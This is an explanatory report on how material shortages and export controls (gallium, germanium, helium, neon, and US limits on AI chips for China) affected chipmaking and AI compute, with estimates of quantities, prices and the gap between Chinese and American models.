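Smuggling gallium is fairly easy because a valuable shipment takes up little space. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, described one method in BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025). Agents in China buy about 200 kg of gallium a month, and a shipping company sends it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. At that rate, this one buyer gets 2,400 kg a year, or about 13% of American gallium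 use. Parker wanted 500 kg a month but feared that larger shipments would attract attention.

The clearest trade figures are for antimony, a metal covered by the same ban and used in flame retardants and ammunition. From December 2024 to April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in nearly the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter. In May 2025, China began a campaign against trade that evades its export controls, and serious offenders can go to prison for more than five years.

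The gallium is harder to trace. American imports more than doubled in 2025, while Chinese exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, fell by 94%. Powers-Riggs and colleagues think that most of the imports were recycled, because they came mainly from places such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which recover gallium from the waste of chip factories. But smuggled gallium labelled as zinc wouldn't appear in China's export figures. China also legally exported wrought gallium, which is more processed. These exports were only 4% lower after the controls than before, and went mainly to Japan and Germany. Some of this metal may have continued to the United States. Companies that move gallium between their own plants in Canada and the United States also inflate the import figures.

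American manufacturers got enough gallium in 2025, wherever it came from. Schnebele estimates that they used slightly more than in 2024 and that their stocks hardly changed. Their imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter, but most of the longer-term decline in these imports came in 2023, before the official ban.

The ban had more effect on germanium. American imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025, to 7,000 kg. Imports of germanium dioxide, which in recent years have come mostly from Belgium and Canada, rose by 55% to 17,000 kg, probably because buyers expected new tariffs on Canadian goods. Total imports of germanium in the two forms fell by a quarter.

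### What a complete stop would cost

Before the ban, the USGS estimated that the American economy would lose $3.4 billion if China stopped exporting both metals to every country for a year, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Gallium alone accounted for $3.1 billion of the central estimate, or about 0.013% of American output.

The USGS first calculated how much metal the rest of the world would have left after using its stocks and spare factories. For gallium, the answer was 39.5% less than before. It then used the price elasticity of demand, ε, to find the price at which buyers would want only that much:

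new price ÷ old price = (1 − 0.395)^(1/ε)

With the USGS's elasticity of −0.53, the price of gallium rises to about 2.6 times its old level. The quantity of germanium falls by only 5.5% and its price rises by 26%, because other countries produce more germanium than gallium and hold larger stocks of it.

The USGS then estimated which American industries would produce less. It assumed that the United States would lose the same share of its supply as everyone else. Using a table of what each of 405 industries buys from the others, it looked for the pattern of production closest to normal that the remaining metal allowed. The semiconductor industry suffered nearly half of the loss from gallium. Higher prices caused only 6% of that loss, and nearly all of the rest came from goods that factories couldn't make.

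The model doesn't let industries switch to other products, such as wireless links instead of fibre, which raises its estimate of the loss. It also leaves out goods that foreign factories could no longer make and sell to Americans, which lowers the estimate. Leaving out these goods matters for AI because the United States imports much of its data-centre equipment.

China's actual restrictions were less complete than the modelled ones, but prices outside China rose much more than the model predicted. One reason may be the elasticity used for gallium, which the USGS warned might be too high for a short disruption. If buyers can hardly reduce their use in the first year, prices have to rise more to balance supply and demand. Companies may also have bought extra metal in case the restrictions tightened. The model predicted too large a fall in quantities, at least for 2025, when American gallium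 use didn't fall.

A stockpile would have been cheap by comparison. A year's supply of gallium for the United States would have cost about $8 million at the average import price in 2024, and about $35 million at the record price of April 2026. Kotasthane (2026) argues in *The Geopolitics of Critical Minerals* that mineral embargoes are weaker than oil blockades partly because countries can stockpile the small quantities they need. They have to do so in advance, because large government purchases during a shortage would raise the price further for everyone else.

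Other countries could eventually produce their own gallium. Plants outside China, Russia and Japan have the capacity to make roughly 100,000 kg a year, five times what the United States uses, but they make none. It's unclear how quickly they could restart. Powers-Riggs and colleagues don't expect the new projects that the American government is funding to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

### How much a data centre needs

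The ban probably didn't slow AI. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, although the ban was in force for most of that year. Compute might have grown faster without the ban, but the shortages that held back AI chips were in packaging and memory. The ban also covered metals, compounds and wafers rather than finished equipment, so an American company could still import servers and lasers that contained Chinese gallium.

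AI data centres also need very little gallium. A data centre that draws one gigawatt can run about 700,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. If its power converters contained 2 square centimetres of gallium nitride per kilowatt, in a layer 5 micrometres thick, they would hold about 5 kg of gallium. Fifty small gallium arsenide lasers per AI chip would add about 1 kg. Factories waste much of the metal, so they might need ten times as much, or about 60 kg. That is less than the roughly 77 kg needed for a single battery of the American THAAD missile-defence system.

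The amount of germanium depends mostly on the type of fibre. Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide and contains roughly 6 milligrams of germanium per kilometre. Multimode fibre, used for short links, has a core about 50 micrometres wide and contains around 250 milligrams per kilometre. If the site had 10 km of fibre for each AI chip, counting every strand, it would contain between 40 kg and 1.8 tons of germanium.

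| One-gigawatt data centre | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Metal needed | about 60 kg | 40–1,800 kg |
| Share of a year's world supply | 0.007% | 0.03–1.2% |
| Cost at the highest prices above | about $0.14 million | $0.2–10 million |

These are rough estimates, and the lower one for germanium ignores waste in fibre factories. But even if the gallium estimate were ten times too low, the site would need less than a thousandth of world output. A site of this size also costs tens of billions of dollars, so its owner could pay many times the normal price for either metal.

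Germanium could become a problem sooner. Building ten such sites a year, all wired with multimode fibre, would take over a tenth of the world's supply. Operators could use more single-mode fibre instead, and some manufacturers already make fibre with a core of pure silica. Power converters can use silicon in place of gallium nitride, though this wastes some electricity. Chip factories would find it harder to replace the germanium in their processors, but they need so little that they could outbid almost anyone for it.

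### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

Japan had already tightened controls on exports of three chemicals to South Korea in July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies in the Second World War. Japan cited security reasons. The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Exporters had been able to get one licence for up to three years of shipments, but now had to apply for each shipment, and a decision could take about 90 days.

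South Korea looked very exposed. Japan supplied around 90% of its imported photoresist and polyimide film, and over 40% of its imported hydrogen fluoride. Samsung and SK Hynix had only enough stock to last weeks or a few months.

The chipmakers adapted before they ran out of materials. Japan approved the first photoresist shipments in August, and Samsung also bought photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. The Korean company Soulbrain was supplying very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride by early 2020, and SK Materials began mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas a few months later. By 2020 South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan were more than 80% below their 2018 level. Photoresist was harder to replace, and most of it still came from Japan.

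No Korean chip factory stopped production because of the controls. The value of South Korea's chip exports did fall by about a quarter in 2019, but memory prices had been falling since late 2018.

South Korea's experience is only a partial guide to gallium, because Japan never banned the exports and soon began to grant licences. Korean firms also needed only to purify a common chemical to a higher standard, using raw material they could buy elsewhere, including from China. A country that wants to produce its own gallium has to add extraction equipment to an alumina refinery or zinc smelter, which it may not have. Export controls can also reduce the supplier's own sales. Japan's sales of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea had still not recovered when it lifted its controls in March 2023.

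## The loss of Qatar's helium in 2026

The loss of Qatar's helium was a harder test of whether losing a material can slow AI than China's gallium ban, because data centres need very little gallium. In March 2026, Iran's war with the United States and Israel stopped about 30% of the world's helium production. Advanced chip factories use the gas constantly, and many of the largest were in countries that bought most of their helium from Qatar. The loss also came during the fastest expansion of AI chipmaking so far. Even so, eight months later no chipmaker appeared to have closed a factory for lack of helium.

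### What helium does in a chip factory

To form transistors, a factory coats a wafer with a layer of material and then etches parts of it away. The wafer has to stay at a constant temperature during etching, because temperature affects the shape of the cuts. Factories therefore blow helium over the back of the wafer to carry heat away very quickly. They may etch a single wafer hundreds of times, according to Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*.

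Argon or nitrogen would also remove some heat. But Mike Corbett, a consultant on chip materials, told Scientific American that helium lets a factory process more wafers an hour, and that chipmakers would already have switched if a cheaper gas worked as well. People call helium irreplaceable in chipmaking partly because replacing it would be slow and expensive. Engineers don't like to change a process that works, and even helium from a new supplier can need months of testing.

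Helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer, so even a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 9% to that cost. Chipmakers can therefore outbid most other buyers.

### A by-product of natural gas

Helium collects underground together with natural gas. To ship its gas by sea, Qatar cools it to about −160°C, which turns the methane into liquefied natural gas (LNG). Helium stays a gas until about −269°C, so it remains in the waste gas. Two of Qatar's three helium plants extract it from this waste gas, so they lose their supply when the LNG plants stop.

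According to the US Geological Survey, the United States produced 81 million cubic metres of helium in 2024, Qatar 64 million, Russia 17 million and Algeria 11 million (USGS 2025). The concentration index for all producers is about 3,250, close to what it would be if three countries had equal shares. Although that is only a third of gallium's index, losing Qatar, the second-largest producer, removes about a third of the supply.

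A higher helium price gives LNG producers little reason to produce more. The state company QatarEnergy estimated that missile damage to its plants would cost it $20 billion a year in revenue. The damage also cut helium production by about 8.8 million cubic metres a year, worth only about $105 million at the 2025 American base price of about $12 per cubic metre (USGS, *Helium and Rare Gases*, 2026).

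Storing helium is difficult because it is bulky as a gas and boils away as a liquid. Leaks from gas tanks are a smaller problem. Lita Shon-Roy, who runs a materials consultancy, estimates them at 0.1–1% a month, or at most about 11% a year. Producers ship helium as a liquid in insulated containers, which keep it cold for 35–48 days. After that it warms up and escapes through the safety valves.

A standard container holds 11,000 gallons of liquid helium, which expands to about 31,000 cubic metres of gas and is worth roughly $370,000 at the base price. The container itself costs about $1 million, so there are few spares. The industry has around 2,000 containers, and the war trapped about 200 of them in the Middle East.

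### Two attacks and a closed strait

QatarEnergy's statements show that production had already stopped before the missile strikes on Ras Laffan, which news reports often confuse with earlier drone attacks. The company stopped producing LNG and associated products on 2 March, after drones attacked its plants at Ras Laffan and Mesaieed, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). Qatar's defence ministry said that Iran had launched the drones. On 4 March, QatarEnergy declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from delivering, as MEED's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to customers* reported. The missile strikes came on 18 March and early on 19 March.

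The two attacks explain why some reports mention a 14% loss of Qatar's helium and others a total loss. QatarEnergy said in The Peninsula's *Missile attacks cause estimated loss of $20 billion in annual revenue* (2026) that the missiles had damaged two LNG production lines, which would take three to five years to repair. The damage cut Qatar's helium exports by 14%, or about 5% of world output, until the lines are repaired. The shutdown and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz kept the rest of Qatar's helium off the market, but that loss could end much sooner.

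The closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably have stopped most of the production even without the drone attacks. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, pointed out that LNG plants have to shut down once their storage tanks are full, and Qatar's LNG tankers have no other route to the ocean.

For months, problems in the Strait of Hormuz delayed the recovery more than damage to the plants did. In June an unnamed source said the undamaged plants could reach full output within a month, according to gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). But on 7 July an attack in the strait hit a Qatari LNG tanker, and The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026) reported no other cargo leaving until 30 July. On 20 September Saad al-Kaabi, QatarEnergy's chief executive and Qatar's energy minister,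 said the company was still producing very little LNG, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (2026).

By early November, LNG loadings had recovered to about half of their pre-war level (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026). On 5 December, Kaabi said the damaged lines would restart by mid-2029 (Cabral, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, 2026). That is near the early end of the original estimate.

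Helium output probably recovered along with LNG, but LNG tanker loadings indicate this only roughly, because helium is shipped in containers on cargo ships. If Qatar exported no helium from March to September and half the usual amount in October and November, the world lost about 43 million cubic metres, nearly a quarter of annual global output.

### Exposure in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan had become far more dependent on Qatar in the years before the war. Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its imports of helium and other rare gases combined in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory for AI chips, imported about 65% of its helium from Qatar, according to *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026).

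American chipmakers were less exposed. Intel and Micron get most of their helium from the United States, according to the research company TechInsights.

### Surplus, stocks and rationing

Before the war, helium producers were making more than they could sell, so the attack did less harm than it would have in a year without a surplus. Kornbluth put the surplus at about 15% of supply, which would cut a 30% loss to a net shortage of about 15%. Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* gives a smaller surplus, with supply of about 184 million cubic metres and demand of about 170 million. If 30% of that supply disappeared, the rest would fall about 24% short of demand.

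The shortage also took time to arrive. Containers that had left Qatar just before the attacks were still on their way to Asia weeks later. Chip factories used to keep only a few days' supply of helium but started stockpiling after the pandemic. In March a South Korean professor of semiconductor devices estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix had several months' worth. Those stocks alone probably can't explain why no factory appeared to have closed by November. Kornbluth also expected other sources to eventually replace more than half of the lost helium, once containers had moved to where they could collect it, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026).

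Suppliers rationed the remaining helium, putting chipmakers and hospitals with MRI scanners ahead of researchers and balloon sellers, according to Physics Today. They could still meet 75–85% of normal demand, which in principle was enough to fill every order from chipmakers and hospitals if those two groups together used less than that. Even so, some chipmakers faced limits. Polar Semiconductor, which has a factory in Minnesota, said one of its three suppliers had restricted its allocation, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

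Recycling probably helped less. Corbett said that chip factories didn't recycle helium because it had always been cheap enough to release into the air. Samsung seems to be an exception, since TechInsights reports that it has a recycling system called HeRS and is investing to adopt it faster. Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese companies are developing systems that recover up to 98% of the helium. A factory with such a system could need as little as a fiftieth as much fresh gas, but systems still in development can't have made much difference in 2026.

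Spot prices, which buyers without a contract pay, doubled in the first weeks of the war as buyers hurried to secure supply, according to Zawya. ADI Analytics' *Helium supply and the Middle East* put them at over $500 per thousand cubic feet, or about $18 per cubic metre, and projected more than $1,000 per thousand cubic feet in severe scenarios. Spot sales are normally only about 2% of the market, so these prices don't show what chipmakers with long-term contracts paid.

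### The switch to American helium

By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The switch took only about four months, although testing a new supplier normally takes months. Some chipmakers had probably approved American helium before the war. SK Hynix, for example, said in March that it had long bought from a range of suppliers.

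Russia introduced temporary controls on helium exports in April. ADI Analytics reports that they last through 2027 and reserve helium for the optical fibre in military drones. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long shortage.

China's helium ban looks more like an attempt to protect Chinese factories than a way to put pressure on foreign buyers, as its gallium ban did. China produced about 3 million cubic metres of helium in 2024, less than 2% of the world total, and imports more than half of what it needs from Qatar, according to the Qatar Financial Centre.

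The table uses 2024 output to show how much more the remaining buyers depend on the United States. The last column overstates the change if Russia and China still export some helium.

| | All producers | Without Qatar | Without Qatar, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, million cubic metres | 185 | 121 | 101 |
| American share | 44% | 67% | 80% |
| Concentration index | about 3,250 | about 4,800 | about 6,600 |

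In *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, Wang (2026) warned about this new dependence. The United States has enough helium underground to last more than a century at the current rate, but companies can extract it only as fast as they process the natural gas that contains it. About 16% of American output in 2024 came from the Cliffside Field in Texas, the site of the helium reserve that the government finished selling to the gas company Messer that year. At the 2024 rate, the 50 million cubic metres left there would last about four years.

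On 23 October 2026 the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials. This makes more federal financing available to producers, and the government will monitor the supply more closely, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. The Geological Survey had put helium on its own list of critical minerals in 2018, but later removed it because it considered the domestic supply secure. Asian buyers can't rely on American exports either. If another shortage threatened American chip factories, the government might restrict exports, as Russia and China did.

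### The forecasts and the output of chips

In March Kornbluth expected the helium shortage to begin within a few weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the credit-rating agency Moody's saw a threat to the supply of chips for AI. Kornbluth was right that suppliers would have to ration helium, but he also expected chipmakers to get high priority, so a helium shortage would not necessarily cause a chip shortage.

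TechInsights' forecast was the most optimistic. On 31 March, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (Hutcheson, 2026) predicted that the loss would hardly affect chip sales. Hutcheson had examined nine earlier disasters, one of which removed half of the world's capacity to make a packaging material. In the 12 months after each disaster, chip sales were on average slightly above their five-year moving average. Unit sales were also about half a percent above their moving average, so higher prices alone don't explain the result.

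This is decent evidence that chipmakers cope well with shocks, but the method could miss some losses. The moving average is centred on each month, so it includes sales from the years after the disaster. A lasting fall in sales would therefore lower the average and look smaller than it was. Nine disasters are also a small sample, and Hutcheson accepts that the monthly differences may be noise.

In *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026), Oxford Economics also got the near term right. It saw no immediate threat to production and expected the AI boom to continue. QFC warned in April that chipmaking could face "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer. It did, but the constraints didn't become widespread.

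Evidence from the factories supports the optimists. About ten weeks into the shortage, TechInsights found that Intel, UMC, GlobalFoundries and Tower had reported no problems. In June, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru, 2026) quoted a Moody's analyst who thought helium would have to become much scarcer to seriously disrupt chipmakers. By the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided "broad" disruption, according to Wang, though there may have been small or local cuts. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

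Sales of AI chips don't show an obvious loss either. Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power sold each quarter was still growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. But that is an average since 2024, which could easily hide a small dip. At that growth rate, a 5% loss of output would delay the trend by less than three weeks.

More detailed sales figures wouldn't completely settle the question, because AI companies wanted more memory than factories could make, and higher prices could have kept revenue rising even if output fell slightly. If a lack of helium had cut SK Hynix's production by a few per cent, buyers would probably have seen it as part of the existing memory shortage. Chipmakers could also have saved their helium for AI chips and made fewer cheap ones. The evidence therefore suggests there was no large loss of AI chips, but it can't rule out a small one. It also doesn't show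 how much the surplus, the stocks, rationing and American helium each helped.

### Neon from Ukraine in 2022

Chipmakers had already lost a large share of their supply of another gas, neon, four years earlier. Neon is the main gas in the lasers that print most circuit patterns, though not the finest. Steel mills collect it as a by-product when they separate oxygen from air, and Ukrainian companies purified much of the crude neon from Russian mills. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two of these companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped production. Together they had made about half of the world's chip-grade neon.

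Neon prices rose several-fold, but the large chipmakers kept their factories running. They had stockpiles, and some had looked for other suppliers after Russia's annexation of Crimea raised prices in 2014. SK Hynix said in October 2022 that neon made in South Korea already met about 40% of its needs. Chip sales fell late that year, mainly because people were buying fewer phones and computers.

The neon shortage was easier to solve because neon comes from the air, so any country with large air-separation plants can start collecting it. A country without helium-bearing natural gas can't replace Qatar's helium this way. It has to import helium from somewhere else or recycle what it has.

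## US limits on advanced chips for China

In October 2022, the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chipmakers got through the losses of helium and neon because they had stocks and could find other suppliers, but China has had fewer such options. Four years after the restrictions began, China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but its best models are only months behind the best American ones.

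### What the rules cover

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered both AI chips and chipmaking tools, to keep China from buying or making the best chips. Many suppliers, such as TSMC and the Korean memory makers, aren't American, but BIS can restrict their sales because it claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology.

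Each round of rules left a gap that companies used. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* summarises the 2023 round, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises the 2024 round.

| Date | What BIS restricted | How companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips with both high speed and fast links to other chips; chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links |
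| October 2023 | Fast chips, however slow their links; sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Nvidia designed the H20, which does less arithmetic but has plenty of memory |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), more tools, and sales to 140 more organisations | Chinese companies had already stockpiled over 10 million stacks of HBM |
| April 2025 | The H20, until July | Smugglers reportedly sold over $1 billion of AI chips in China within months |
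| November 2026 | Chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Too early to tell |

The government has also loosened or dropped some rules. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and officials now judge each application separately. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

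By late 2026 the Chinese government was holding back more H200s than the US government was. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason.

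A day earlier, BIS had restricted overseas rental, the main legal way for Chinese companies to use American chips without importing them. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reported that exporters now face restrictions on supplying data centres that sell "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of resale (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

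### The forecast behind the rules

The policy rests on a forecast that the country with the most compute will have the best AI, and with it a stronger economy and military. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the US should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, not only stay a few generations ahead. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, as arguing that a lead in compute "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time".

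This forecast can come true only if the rules reduce China's compute and the lack of compute holds back Chinese models. The evidence that China has little compute is much stronger than the evidence that this has held back its models.

### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about 25%. China's share had fallen over time, but this estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

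Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the smuggling in two ways. One method adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, then assumes that only about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. Its middle estimate is 530,000 H100 equivalents. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gives a middle estimate of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

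Smuggled chips would raise China's share of world compute to a little over 8%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a similar, later estimate from customs records, that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The records also support the claim that smuggling is common, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

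If 660,000 H100 equivalents are a third of the total, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have added about 30% to that. China's refusal to import them suggests that the government values a domestic chip industry more than a quick increase in compute.

### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The Ascends are also much less powerful, so their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia.

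Even this output depends on foreign parts. The table divides the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use.

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Slower memory is good enough for some of the work of running a model but less suitable when the chip has to read a lot of data for each calculation. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

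The processors are a problem too. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet scanners, so it fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei could compensate with larger processor dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect (the yield) falls exponentially with their area:

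yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres between its 2025 and 2026 chips, probably to increase the share without defects. If SMIC's process left 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, the smaller dies would raise that share from 26% to 45%.

Making more memory would only partly close China's compute gap, because Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as China's memory makers can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer chips will get nine times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's, so the total gap will still be about 100 times.

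Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks. Each model gets a capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The index assumes that a model's expected result depends on the difference between them:

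expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* is how steeply results improve as models become more capable. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models were on average seven months behind the best American ones on this index from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that led the index was American. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The gap had been three months in October 2025.

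The gap between open and closed models is a reasonable guide to the gap between China and the US. Several of the strongest open models in early 2026 were Chinese, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. Open models and Chinese models aren't exactly the same group, though, since OpenAI has released an open model and Alibaba keeps some of its best Qwen models closed.

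Four months may be an underestimate, though. Epoch AI also found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 five months earlier.

Other comparisons of open and closed models give a wider range.

| Comparison | Open models behind by |
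|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Hacking ability, UK government institute, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking ability, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, and the British estimate comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, which may be why the gap is larger on private ones. For the same reason, developers' own comparisons are weak evidence. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude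 Fable 5 on 12.

### How DeepSeek trained a strong model with little compute

Chinese developers kept the gap small partly by getting more out of each chip. The best-known example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation for training compute is:

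6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If all its parameters had been active, DeepSeek's V3 would have needed 18 times as much computation to train. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, over six times as many as V3. But an updated V3 scores about 11 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. It set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips, which helped make up for the slow links that the 2022 rule had imposed on the H800. Training took less than two months on 2,048 of these chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

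DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that developers can manage with fewer American chips. It isn't evidence that they can do without them, because it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could legally sell there until the rules changed in late 2023.

A later DeepSeek model, V3.2, gives a rough idea of how far efficiency can make up for limited computing power. Released in December 2025, it took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as many. If leading developers increase their training compute fourfold a year, a 16-fold gap equals two years of growth. But V3.2 scored close to OpenAI's o3, released less than eight months earlier. Better methods probably account for much of the difference between the two-year gap in compute and the shorter lag in performance, although DeepSeek may also have learned from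 American models.

Efficiency can't close the gap permanently, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American companies can use them on far more chips.

### Open models and Chinese chips

The controls may also have affected how Chinese developers release their models. A company with few chips can't serve hundreds of millions of users from its own data centres, but if it publishes its model, other companies can run it on their own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of such open models, and reports that Chinese chips already run popular ones and are starting to train new models.

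The Chinese state pays for much of the domestic supply chain. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It also restricts imports of the H200, which guarantees customers for Huawei. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

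Training on Chinese chips has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. More recently, the delivery company Meituan has said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If other developers can do the same, the shortage of American chips will matter less, though Chinese factories would still have to make enough chips.

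### How much comes from copying American models

Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger American model and training their own models on its answers. This saves compute because the most compute-intensive learning already took place when the stronger model was trained.

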